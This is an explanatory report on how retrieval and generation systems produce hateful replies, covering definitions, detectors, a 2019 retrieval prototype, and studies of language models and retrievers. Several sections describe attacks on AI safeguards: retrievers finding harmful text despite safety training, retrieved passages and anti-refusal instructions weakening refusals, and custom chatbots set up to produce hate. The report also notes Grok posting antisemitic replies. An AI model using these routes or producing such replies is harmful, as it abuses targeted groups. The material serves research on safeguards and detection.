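# Hateful Replies from Text Generation and Retrieval Systems: Misuse, Harm and Safeguards

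## Hateful replies and the two ways a machine can produce them

A hateful reply answers someone else's message by attacking or demeaning people because of an identity such as their religion, ethnicity, gender or disability. A computer program can produce one in two ways. A retrieval system searches a store of existing texts and posts the one that fits best, so it only repeats what someone has already written. A generation system composes a new answer word by word. Today it is usually a large language model, which has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Both techniques come from ordinary chatbots. *Deep Retrieval-Based Dialogue Systems* (2019) lists two commercial products, Alibaba's shopping assistant AliMe and Microsoft's social bot XiaoIce, as successes for retrieval.

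### Hate speech, toxicity and abuse

International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, according to the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*. The UN's working definition covers any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group because of who they are, such as their religion, nationality, race or gender. Images, memes and gestures count as well as words. The definition applies only to attacks on individuals or groups, and it excludes attacks on states, public officials, religious leaders and articles of faith. It is wider than the incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence that international law prohibits.

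*HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a test of hate speech detectors on machine-written text, uses the United Nations definition of hate speech. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of test cases for detectors, uses a narrower definition that counts only abuse aimed at a fixed list of protected groups, or at people for belonging to one.

Toxicity is a broader label. Its most familiar definition comes from Perspective, a free scoring service run by Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines it as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service separately scores insults, profanity, threats and identity attacks, and the identity attack score comes closest to measuring hate speech. Much of the research on machine-written abuse relies on Perspective scores,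 but new work will soon need another tool because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets the service's closing date at 31 December 2026.

*Tackling Online Abuse* (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova, 2019) defines abuse as any expression meant to denigrate or offend a particular person or group. It distinguishes explicit abuse, which uses expletives, slurs or threats, from implicit abuse, which uses sarcasm, metaphor or ambiguity. It also separates directed abuse, which targets an individual, from generalised abuse, which targets a whole group. Both people and machines find implicit and generalised abuse harder to spot.

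Usage is untidy. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) places hate speech under toxicity, beside abusive language and sexual harassment. In *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), hate speech falls under both offensive and abusive language, and only the abusive kind has a strong element of intent. A few cases show why the words are not interchangeable:

- A driver swears at a stranger over a parking space. The message is toxic and abusive, but identity plays no part in it, so it is not hate speech.
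- A commenter writes, in calm and correct prose, that followers of a certain religion are unfit to live among other people. This is hate speech without a rude word in it.
- Someone curses on finding the house keys missing. The sentence contains profanity and attacks nobody.
- A campaigner quotes a hateful slogan in order to condemn it. The hateful words are all there, and the message opposes them.

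Counting toxic replies is therefore not the same as counting hateful ones, because the count will include angry replies that aren't hateful, such as the driver's, and may well miss bigotry that is calmly worded.

### What changes when the text is a reply

A reply is addressed to a particular recipient, takes part of its meaning from an earlier message, and is also read by others following the thread, whereas a standalone post is addressed to whoever comes across it.

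*Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022) measures how much the earlier message affects whether people judge a reply hateful. The study collected 6,846 pairs of Reddit comments, each made up of a parent comment and a reply. One group of crowdworkers read the parent and then labelled the reply as hate, neutral or counter-hate (counterspeech, which answers hate in order to refute it or support its target). A second group labelled the same replies without seeing the parent. Of the replies labelled as hate when the parent was visible, 57.4% were also labelled as hate without it, while 34.2% were labelled neutral and 8.4% counter-hate. Counter-hate was even harder to recognise without the parent. Only 26.2% of those replies kept the label, while 55.1% were labelled neutral and 18.7% hate. (The paper's prose describes these shifts in the opposite direction, but the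 rows of its table add up to 100% only when read this way.) Some of the change must be ordinary disagreement, since different people did the two rounds of labelling. The pairs were also found by searching for hate words, so the percentages do not describe Reddit at large.

In one of their pairs, a commenter imagines hitting a woman with a piece of furniture, and someone replies by recommending a harder object. Read alone, the reply could be about building materials. In another, a commenter disparages women and someone replies with a vulgar insult. That reply looks hateful when read alone, but in context it is an objection to the hateful comment.

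A retrieval system can make a harmless stored sentence hateful by posting it in reply to the wrong message. A filter that checks each stored text on its own will pass that sentence.

Albanyan and Blanco (2022), in *Pinpointing Fine-Grained Relationships between Hateful Tweets and Replies*, labelled 5,652 real replies to hateful tweets. One in five countered the hate. Of those, only 21% gave a reason for disagreeing, while 38% (about 8% of all replies) attacked the tweet's author, which Albanyan and Blanco note is arguably hate speech too. Among the replies that did not counter the hate, 22% (about 18% of all replies) added more of it. Some 5,000 of the replies answered just 310 tweets, so a small number of threads strongly affect these shares. Still, anyone who builds a system from natural replies to hateful posts will collect a good deal of abuse from both sides of the argument.

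Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, go further and deny that toxicity is a property of a text. Most detectors compute a label y = f(x) from an isolated text x. They argue that adding context C, which gives y = f(x, C), improves the prediction but still wrongly treats toxicity as a fixed property to be detected. They propose giving an event (x, C, a), where a is the audience, two scores between 0 and 1, one for how strongly that audience perceives a breach of its norms and one for how much stress the breach causes. An obscene message in Chinese scores low when the recipient reads no Chinese, but may score high when the recipient does.

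The proposal explains the Reddit results well, but it has a drawback for automated replies. A program must decide whether to post a reply before anyone has read it, when there is no stress to measure. A detector can then estimate only the first quantity, and only for an assumed audience. Berezin and colleagues accept this use of existing detectors, provided that users state which audience they are assuming.

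### Finding words and writing them

*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) provides a useful notation. A thread is a sequence of messages m₀, m₁ and so on up to the latest. A generator G answers message mᵢ using that message and some contextual information Cᵢ, so its reply is G(mᵢ, Cᵢ). A retrieval system instead scores every candidate in a fixed collection R for how well it suits mᵢ and returns the one with the highest score, so it can only give replies that are already in R.

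Retrieved and generated replies differ first in how well they fit the conversation. A retrieved reply reads like a person's because a person wrote it, but they wrote it in answer to a different message. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2021) notes that such replies sometimes have little to do with the conversation at hand, and a small collection makes the problem worse. A generated reply can take up the details of the post it answers. Until a few years ago, generated replies were lower in quality, and *Crossing the Conversational Chasm* (2021) describes them as often vague, incoherent and ungrammatical. That criticism no longer applies. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) leaves fluency and grammar out of its list of desired properties, on the grounds that current models already handle them reliably.

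Because a retrieved reply is a copy, a moderator who holds the original can find it by plain text matching. This method can fail on a generated reply because the text may be new.

Retrieval requires someone to gather and clean the collection in advance, but each search then takes little computing. Generation requires a large model that must run again for every word, though an operator can rent the model or download an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone may run and alter. Either method takes almost no human labour per reply.

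A bare retrieval system has no equivalent of the safety training that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Its maker can only keep hateful text out of the collection or check the result before posting.

Some systems combine the two methods. *Crossing the Conversational Chasm* describes hybrids that retrieve a set of candidate replies and pass them, with the user's message, to a generative model that writes the final answer. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the general form of this design. The retrieved texts need not be replies; they may be encyclopedia entries, news stories or social media posts. Hateful material in the retrieved texts can influence an answer without appearing in it word for word.

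### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Retrieval depends on a way to compare meanings, since a new post will seldom share its exact wording with a stored one. The usual tool is the embedding, a list of numbers that stands for a text, often hundreds of numbers long. A neural network learns to assign these lists so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Cosine similarity then measures how nearly two embeddings, a and b, point in the same direction:

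cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The denominator is the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

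A simple retrieval system embeds every stored post once and each new post as it arrives. It ranks the stored posts by their similarity to the new one and can then return the reply that someone once gave to the closest match. The 2019 prototype behind *The Impact of Toxic Replies on Twitter Conversations* works broadly in this way, with a second ranking step to choose among the matches. High similarity mostly indicates a shared subject, so a post that attacks a group and one that defends it may have similar embeddings. A system that relies on cosine similarity alone can then answer one with a reply meant for the other.

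Detectors use embeddings too. According to Mishra and colleagues, the first neural approach to abuse detection came from Djuric and colleagues (2015), who embedded about 950,000 comments from Yahoo! Finance and trained a classifier on the embeddings. Given one hateful and one clean comment at random, the classifier ranked the hateful one higher about 80% of the time, compared with 79% for classifiers based on word counts.

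### Precision, recall and F1

Three scores recur in reports on detectors. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are hateful. Recall is the share of hateful texts that the detector flags. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 replies are hateful, and a detector flags 120 replies, 80 of them correctly. Its precision is 80/120, or 0.67, its recall is 80/100, or 0.80, and its F1 is 0.73. Its accuracy, the share of all replies it labels correctly, is 94%, but a detector that flagged nothing would still reach 90%.

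The kind of F1 also matters. Shen and colleagues report a macro-averaged F1, which is the mean of the F1 scores for the hateful and harmless classes. The detector above scores 0.73 on the hateful class and 0.97 on the harmless class, so its macro-averaged F1 is 0.85.

An average score can also hide a particular weakness. When Röttger and colleagues ran Perspective on their cases in 2020, it correctly passed 98% of harmless sentences containing profanity but only 15.6% of sentences that quoted hate to denounce it. Perspective has changed since then, but this kind of weakness is the important one for replies, because counterspeech often quotes what it answers.

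Most detectors still judge each comment by itself, as *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) and *Context Matters* (2025) both observe. People plainly need the parent comment to label a reply, but adding the conversation helps detectors only sometimes. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews earlier attempts. In some, usernames, article titles or previous comments raised F1 by 2 to 6 points, while in others generic context made no difference or made detection worse.

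### Three routes to a machine-made hateful reply

The same hateful reply can come about in two quite different ways. In the first, an operator builds a bot to produce it. Shen and colleagues cite GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a 4chan message board known for racism. Bots running it published 15,000 posts in one day, around a tenth of everything on the platform. Shen and colleagues also found custom versions of ChatGPT in OpenAI's public store that their makers had set up to produce hate. OpenAI can remove those bots, but no model provider oversees an operator who uses an open-weight model or a retrieval system, so the platform where the replies appear is the main place to stop them.

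On the second route, a user provokes a public chatbot that its developer meant to be harmless. Safety training makes this harder, as may a guard model, a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. The third route requires no hostile person. The developer's own system answers an ordinary message with hate because of a fault in its training data, its instructions or the texts it retrieves.

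Real incidents do not always fit into one category. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that after Grok posted antisemitic replies in July 2025, its team blamed a faulty update, while Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the chatbot, said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The first explanation points to the developer and the second to users, and both can be true.

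### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about one link in this chain is weak evidence about the next. A working prototype proves that a method is possible, but not how often people use it. Public incidents come to light because they are striking, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such incidents occur. Field trials involve real users, but the automated replies they test are counterspeech, so the results apply to hateful replies only by analogy.

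| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Built prototypes | Can this design produce a hateful reply that readers find fitting? |
| Controlled prompting | How often does a given model write hateful text under set conditions? |
| Observation of deployed chatbots | What has happened in public, and what set it off? |
| Studies of recipients | What do hateful replies do to the people who read them and to the conversation? |
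| Detector benchmarks | How much machine-written hate does a classifier catch, and how much harmless text does it flag? |
| Safeguard tests | How often does a safeguard stop a harmful request or answer? |
| Field trials | How do real users behave after an automated reply? |

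## Experiments with retrieved replies

Nazanin Salehabadi (2019) set out to show that a program can answer tweets with hate using only replies that people have already posted. The work was part of a master's thesis in computer science at the University of Texas at Arlington, completed in December 2019 and supervised by Shirin Nilizadeh. The thesis also studied how toxic replies affect Twitter conversations. It aimed to "demonstrate the feasibility of automatically generating hate replies to some tweets", but the program is a retrieval system because it reuses existing replies and doesn't write new ones.

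### The 2019 thesis

The work on hateful replies had four steps:

1. Salehabadi built a database of toxic tweets and replies.
2. A retrieval model took a new tweet and found the N best tweet-reply matches for it in the database. It used Doc2vec, a method that turns a whole text into an embedding.
3. A ranking algorithm picked the best hateful reply from those N matches. It used Word2vec, which makes embeddings for single words.
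4. Salehabadi built some alternative systems for comparison and ran several studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments.

The thesis's abstract describes this design but gives no results. It omits the size of the database, the value of N, the alternatives Salehabadi tried and how the paid workers judged the replies. The thesis is therefore good evidence that one student could build such a system in 2019, but it provides none about whether the system's replies were convincing.

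Retrieval was a sensible choice at the time. *Empowering NGOs in Countering Online Hate Messages* still used it in 2021 to suggest counterspeech, partly because neural generators needed more data than the project had collected.

A generic insult suits almost any post, so people might rate a toxic reply as fitting even if the program had drawn it at random. An evaluation would have to compare retrieved replies with random ones from the same database to show that the embeddings help find more fitting replies.

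How hateful the replies are depends on the labels in the database. *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (Salehabadi, Groggel and colleagues, 2022), which continued the thesis's other line of work with new tweets from April 2020, describes how such labels can be made. The team removed links and punctuation, turned emojis into words and machine-translated the roughly 15% of tweets that were not in English. They then ran every tweet through Perspective, the scoring service described earlier, which offers a toxicity score and a severe toxicity score meant for very hateful or aggressive comments. To choose between the two, two people labelled 200 random tweets by hand. The toxicity score matched the human labels on 94% of the tweets and the severe toxicity score on 96%, so the team used the severe toxicity score.

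Those percentages overstate the agreement because some of it would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.64 for toxicity and 0.69 for severe toxicity. A high percentage with a middling kappa usually means that one of the labels is rare. The published figures imply that only about 7% to 9% of the sample was toxic, or 14 to 18 tweets, which is too few to give much confidence in the labels on a quarter of a million tweets.

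Toxicity is also the wrong label for this purpose, because it covers attacks on bigots as well as by them. Some people answer a hateful tweet by insulting its author, and a filter that selects toxic replies would keep the rudest of these. A system that draws on them could abuse the person who posted the hate, which its operator may not want.

### How Word2vec and Doc2vec learn their vectors

Word2vec learns its vectors by predicting words. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes two versions of this task. In continuous bag-of-words (CBOW), the program averages the vectors of the four words before a gap and the four words after it, then uses the average to predict the missing word. In skip-gram, the program uses one word to predict its neighbours. For each word, it draws a random number R, from 1 to 10 in the paper's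 experiments, and predicts the R words on either side, so it predicts close neighbours more often than distant ones.

All the vectors start out random. For each guess the program computes a score yᵢ for every word i in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(y_w) / Σᵢ exp(yᵢ)

It then shifts the vectors slightly to make the actual word more probable, and moves on to the next position in the text. Mikolov and colleagues trained on about 6 billion words from Google News. The sum in the formula covers their whole vocabulary of a million words, so computing it for every guess would be very slow. They avoided this by arranging the vocabulary as a binary tree, in which the program reaches a word through a series of two-way choices. A balanced tree would need about 20 choices for a million words (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20). They used a Huffman tree, which gives frequent words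 shorter paths and so roughly halves the work. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) made skip-gram even faster and gave whole phrases their own vectors.

Word2vec gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar surroundings, without using definitions. "Keeper" and "goalkeeper" both appear near "saved" and "penalty", so the program must give them similar vectors to make similar predictions. Opposites often occur in similar surroundings too, as "win" and "lose" do near "match" and "season". This is one reason why embeddings are better at matching subjects than opinions.

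Mikolov and colleagues tested the vectors with analogies. If you take the vector for "biggest", subtract "big" and add "small", the nearest word by cosine distance should be "smallest". Even a synonym counted as a mistake. In one comparison, with 640 numbers per vector, skip-gram's answers were correct for 55% of the questions about meaning (such as which country a capital belongs to) and 59% of the questions about grammar. CBOW's were correct for 24% and 64%.

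Ranking replies requires vectors for whole texts. A simple way to get one is to average the Word2vec vectors of the words in the text. The average ignores word order, so "United beat City" and "City beat United" have the same vector.

Doc2vec, the popular name for the paragraph vector, deals with part of this problem by giving each text its own vector. *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents* (Le and Mikolov, 2014) introduced the method. The main version again predicts words, combining the text's vector with the vectors of the preceding words to guess the next one. All texts share the same word vectors, so "penalty" has the same vector everywhere. The program uses a text's vector in every guess within that text and nowhere else. Over many guesses, the text's vector comes to capture information that helps predict the next word but is missing from the few words before it, which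 is mostly the topic. A simpler version uses the text's vector alone to predict words sampled from the text. Le and Mikolov recommend using both versions together.

A new tweet has no vector yet, so the program has to train one. It adds a vector for the tweet and adjusts only that vector, keeping everything it learned earlier fixed, until the vector predicts the tweet's words as well as it can. The program can then use the cosine formula to compare this vector with the stored ones.

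Le and Mikolov tested the method by classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. A classifier that used paragraph vectors had an error rate of 12.2%, compared with 19.9% for one that used averaged word vectors. *Document Embedding with Paragraph Vectors* (2015) reports a test closer to what the thesis needed, in which the vectors worked well for finding related Wikipedia entries and research articles.

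Tweets are a harder case than articles because they contain so little text. In the film-review experiment, the main version predicted each word from the seven before it. Only eight words in a 15-word tweet have seven words before them, and the program must fit hundreds of numbers to those eight predictions. Slang and misspellings make this worse because words that were rare in training have poor vectors. The film-review result suggests that single sentences can be enough, but professional critics write more regular prose than people arguing on Twitter.

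### A worked example with football posts

A simplified example, which does not use the thesis's exact formula, shows why a system might search in two stages. Each text has a vector of two numbers. The first measures how much the text concerns the result of a match, and the second how much it concerns the goalkeeper. In a real embedding, most of the numbers have no meaning that a person could name. All the vectors have length 1 or very close to it, so the cosine similarity of two texts is effectively the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers.

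| Text | Vector | Similarity to the new post |
|---|---|---|
| New post: "We lost again, but what a game from our keeper" | (0.6, 0.8) | |
| Stored post A: "Beaten again, though the keeper did fine" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |
| Stored post B: "Our keeper is superb" | (0, 1) | 0.80 |
| Stored post C: "Another defeat" | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Reply to A: "That makes five defeats in a row" | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Reply to B: "Best keeper in the league, shame about the results" | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 |

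In the retrieval stage, the program compares the new post with the stored posts. For stored post A, the sum is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. With N = 2, the program keeps posts A and B and drops post C.

In the ranking stage, the program compares the new post with the replies to A and B. The reply to A scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60 and the reply to B scores 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.96 ≈ 0.94, so the program posts the reply to B. If it had stopped after retrieval and used the reply to the closest post, it would have answered praise for a goalkeeper with a remark about five defeats, which might not be true of this team.

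With N = 1, there is only one reply to rank, but a large N brings in replies to posts that have little in common with the new one. The program never evaluates the reply to C, even if it would have suited the new post well.

The ranking is also flawed because it gives higher scores to replies that resemble the post. A reply that repeated the post would get the highest possible score, 1. Good replies usually add something, and hostile ones often share the post's subject but disagree with it. Similarity is therefore a rough measure of how well a reply fits, and it is least reliable for replies that depend on opposing the post.

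### Six modern retrievers

Retrieval has improved a great deal since 2019. Many modern retrievers learn from pairs of questions and passages that answer them, so they can match a question to its answer even when the two share few words. Some also accept instructions about the kind of text to look for.

In *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) tested whether six instruction-following retrievers would find harmful text on request. They used AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests that researchers often use to test language models. They had a language model without strong safeguards write one document in answer to each request. They then split the documents into 1,796 short passages and mixed these with passages from the English Wikipedia. They counted a retriever as successful on a request if its top-ranked passage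 came from the document written for that request. For comparison, they ran the retrievers on trivia questions and on Natural Questions, a standard set of harmless queries.

| Retriever | Right passage first, all 520 requests | Right passage first, 65 harassment requests | Any harmful passage first, all 520 requests | Right passage first, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 15.96% | 10.77% | 43.08% | 44.52% |
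| Contriever | 50.19% | 52.31% | 90.77% | 40.58% |
| LLM2Vec | 61.35% | 70.77% | 99.04% | 50.91% |
| NV-Embed | 59.04% | 70.77% | 97.50% | 59.61% |
| Promptriever | 49.23% | 58.46% | 99.42% | 50.22% |
| BGE-en-icl | 52.69% | 55.38% | 93.85% | 62.66% |

Four of the six retrievers ranked the right passage first for more than half of the requests, and Promptriever fell just short of half. When retrievers could return five passages, all except DPR included the right one for more than 70% of requests.

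The last four retrievers in the table are adapted language models. The models behind LLM2Vec and Promptriever had gone through safety training, but it made little difference, and LLM2Vec had the best score of all on the harmful requests. This is not very surprising, since a language model refuses by writing text, and the adapted model produces only a list of numbers.

BehnamGhader and colleagues divide AdvBench into categories, none of them specifically for hate. The closest is "Harassment & Bullying", which must contain 65 of the 520 requests (12.5%) to match the percentages they report for each category. This share is only a rough guide to how much of AdvBench concerns hate, because harassment is not always hate speech and other categories may include a few hateful requests. Five of the six retrievers did better on the harassment requests than on the full set.

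The test was also easier than a real search in some ways. A language model had written each harmful passage to answer a specific request, and BehnamGhader and colleagues warn that retrievers may favour machine-written text. The rest of the collection was Wikipedia, which has few passages that could compete with a direct answer to a harmful request, whereas a collection of real social media posts would contain thousands that nearly match. The column for "any harmful passage" is therefore the least informative in the table.

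The task also differs from the thesis's. AdvBench consists of requests, and a good passage fulfills the request. A social media post makes no particular request, and dozens of quite different replies could suit it. The study shows that modern retrievers find harmful text well, even when the underlying model has had safety training, but it doesn't measure how well they would choose a reply.

### Language models that answer from retrieved texts

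BehnamGhader and colleagues then tested RAG by passing the retrieved passages to language models. NV-Embed selected up to ten passages for each harmful request, and three models used them to write answers: Llama 3, Gemma 2 and the same Mistral model that had written the harmful passages. Meta's guard model, Llama Guard, judged the answers. All three models gave more harmful answers with the passages than without them. With ten passages, 67.12% of the answers from the safety-trained, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 were judged harmful.

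The instructions that came with the passages also pressed the models not to refuse, so the passages alone may not account for the whole 67%.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five open-weight models harmful questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. Llama 3.1 gave the correct harmful answer to 6.4% of the questions with no documents and to 41.3% when the documents included the answer. Phi-4 rose from 10.4% to 41.0%. The other three models started between 15.9% and 26.0% and rose to between 74.9% and 90.7%.

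Some of that rise occurred because the documents supplied information the models lacked. The same models answered under 10% of harmless questions correctly from memory, because the questions were obscure, and over 80% once they had the right document. A model that fails to give a harmful answer may simply lack the information. But the models' safety training clearly worked poorly once they had the answer, and separate ratings of the answers' harmfulness were also highest in that condition for all five models.

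Documents on the same topic without the answer had a much weaker effect. For Gemma, Llama and Ministral, the share of harmful answers was about the same as without documents, or lower. Qwen was the exception. In one case it refused a question without documents, but with related ones it noted that the answer was missing and then gave harmful instructions anyway. Random documents made every model safer, largely because the models replied that the documents did not cover the question. The main risk therefore comes from harmful content in the input, since a long input is not enough to undo safety training and, for most of these models, neither is a dangerous topic.

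This evidence is only indirectly about hateful replies. Hate speech and hate crimes account for 34 of the 987 questions in the full benchmark, and for 33 of the 346 in the balanced subset behind these results. The questions ask for information, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser deliberately left out requests to write harmful content. Radiological weapons and explosives lead their list of the topics where documents most increased the share of harmful answers, and hate is not on that list. The three automatic judges also gave different results for hate speech questions. Averaged over all models and conditions, WildGuard flagged 25.0% of the answers and Llama Guard flagged 15.5%. All five models have only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger commercial systems may behave differently.

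Neither study gave a model hateful posts and asked it to write a similar reply. Such examples would probably make a hateful reply easier to get, but this is an extrapolation from how the models handled other harmful material.

### Where retrieval falls short

A system that can only repeat existing replies needs a large stock of them, and toxic replies on any one subject are scarcer than the size of a social network suggests. Salehabadi and colleagues began their 2022 study with more than 3.6 million random tweets. Removing retweets and tweets in other languages left 441,152, of which only 85,389 had received a reply from another user within 48 hours. This gave them about 172,000 replies. If replies were toxic as often as the 200 tweets they checked by hand, the collection would contain perhaps 12,000 to 15,000 toxic ones, spread across all the subjects people were discussing on Twitter that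 week. Many would not be hateful. An operator could collect far more by searching for particular subjects or words, but the database would still have no replies about a new event until people had posted about it.

Retrieved replies also fit new messages only loosely, because real replies are full of details from the original conversation, such as names, dates, "he" or "she", and references to earlier messages. In the football example, the remark about five defeats applies to one team's season. A stored insult that names one group makes no sense when the program sends it to a member of another. Vague replies fit the most messages, but a program that relies on them will soon repeat itself.

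Better retrievers help with this only up to a point. BehnamGhader and colleagues had a language model write ten passages for each of 50 harmful requests, along with a detailed description of each passage. Given a description, Promptriever placed the right passage near the top, at an average rank of about 2 on a scale from 0 to 100, but the descriptions were drawn from the passages themselves and mostly listed their contents. *Beyond Content Relevance* tested retrievers on qualities other than subject, such as intended audience, format and length, and found that most did not follow the instructions properly. Tone and attitude towards the reader are closer to those qualities than to subject matter, so a retriever will probably find a reply on the right subject more reliably than one with the right attitude.

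Copying also makes a reply easier to detect. Plain text matching finds only exact copies, but a platform can find near copies by embedding each incoming reply and checking whether it lies very close to one that moderators have already removed. Moderators can thus find hateful replies with the same kind of search that a bot uses to retrieve them, and operators of search indexes can filter such text out before anyone retrieves it. These checks work best on replies that are hateful in any context, since blocking a sentence that is hateful only in some contexts would also block innocent uses of it.

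## Experiments with generated text

A generation system doesn't need a stock of old replies. Whether its reply is hateful depends on the text the model was trained on, the post it is answering, and any later training by its developer. The first experiments studied models that readily produced abuse, while recent ones mostly measure how often models still produce it after safety training.

### How a language model comes to write abuse

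At each step, a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) If c stands for the post and any instructions, the probability of a whole reply is the product of all these steps:

P(reply | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × P(w₃ | c, w₁, w₂) × …

The post and the instructions appear in every term, so a hostile post affects every word of the answer.

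A language model usually picks each word at random, weighted by probability. Suppose a fan complains about a penalty decision and the reply so far is "That referee is a". The model might give "disgrace" a probability of 0.5, "joke" 0.3 and "legend" 0.2. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours the most likely words. At a temperature of 1, it uses the probabilities as they are. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales the results, which gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Because the choice is random, the same request can produce a polite answer on one try and an insult on the next, so experimenters repeat each request several times.

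This procedure does not separate abuse from other text, so a model trained on many online quarrels will predict that insults follow insults. Developers of public chatbots therefore train this base model further to follow instructions and decline harmful ones, which produces an instruction-tuned model.

*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) tested seven open models by giving each one the openings of sentences, some toxic and some harmless, and scoring the toxicity of its continuations with Perspective.

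| Model | Toxic text after toxic openings | Toxic text after harmless openings |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 99.5% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 79.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 98.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 62.8% | 2.6% |

Zhang and colleagues describe these percentages as average toxicity scores, but that cannot be right because base Mistral's expected maximum score was only 0.86. They are more likely the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation, which is the usual measure in such tests. If so, the percentages are higher than the chance that any single continuation is toxic.

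Instruction tuning reduced toxic text by about four-fifths or more when the opening was harmless, but by only a fifth to a third when the opening was toxic. The continuations mostly matched the tone of the opening. The toxic continuations scored high for profanity and insults but much lower for identity attacks, so most of them were probably not hate speech.

### HateGAN and the scarcity of hateful tweets

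*HateGAN* (Cao and Lee, 2020) presents an early system that generates hateful tweets to help train hate speech detectors. Such tweets are scarce in the labelled data used for training, making up only 1,430 of the 24,783 tweets in one widely used dataset.

HateGAN has three parts. A generator writes a tweet of up to 20 words. A discriminator, which learns alongside it, estimates whether the tweet is real. A toxicity scorer, which had already learned from about 160,000 labelled comments, rates how toxic the tweet is and how far it attacks an identity. The generator's reward for a tweet x is

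r(x) = D(x) + σT(x)

where D(x) is the discriminator's score, T(x) is the toxicity scorer's and σ sets the balance between them. If σ is too small, the generator has little reason to write hate. If it is too large, a string of slurs that nobody would mistake for a tweet could earn the highest reward.

Neither scorer can score an unfinished tweet, so the program estimates the value of each new word by completing the tweet at random several times and averaging the rewards. It then adjusts the generator to make words with higher estimated values more probable.

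Cao and Lee trained HateGAN on about 140,000 tweets from four datasets and added the text it generated to the training data of three detectors, each tested on two datasets. The detectors' F1 for hateful tweets rose in all six comparisons, by an average of 5 percentage points. Much of that average comes from a 12-point gain in one comparison; the other gains were between 2 and 4 points. Repeating the real hateful tweets in the training data raised this F1 more than HateGAN did in all six comparisons. However, it lowered the overall score in five of them, while HateGAN raised the overall score in all six.

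HateGAN is good evidence that a program could generate hateful tweets in 2020 without a person writing each one. The evidence that the tweets would pass for human writing is much weaker. Cao and Lee call them coherent, but several of the six they print are barely grammatical. The tweets are also not replies to anyone.

### Chatbots that learned from human threads

In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) built ToxiChat, a collection of 2,000 Reddit threads with machine-generated replies. They chose half of the threads because a classifier had judged the last comment offensive. To each thread they added one reply from DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on 147 million Reddit threads, and one from GPT-3, a much larger general model from OpenAI. Five paid workers then marked which comments in each thread were offensive and whether each comment agreed with those before it.

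Of the human replies to offensive comments, 42% agreed with the comment, compared with 13% of the replies to safe comments. Baheti and colleagues suggest that people who dislike an offensive comment often prefer not to answer it, so the replies come from people who share its view. In an automated analysis of 5 million threads, agreement was also about three times as likely after an offensive comment as after a safe one. DialoGPT and GPT-3 had learned this pattern and were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

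Context can make harmless words offensive, such as when a reply agrees with an offensive comment. The workers judged 91% of the human replies that agreed with an offensive comment to be offensive.

DialoGPT's developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data. This reduced profanity, which appeared in only 3% of its offensive replies, compared with 40% of GPT-3's and 66% of the Reddit users'. But DialoGPT still generated 179 offensive replies to the 2,000 threads, while GPT-3 generated 389. Both models' offensive replies targeted individuals more often than demographic groups, so many were personal abuse and not hate speech, although women were a frequent target.

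The labels are rather noisy. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among the workers beyond chance, was 0.42 for offensiveness and 0.22 for agreement with earlier comments. The team counted a reply as offensive or agreeing if at least two of the five workers marked it so, and this low threshold probably raised all the percentages.

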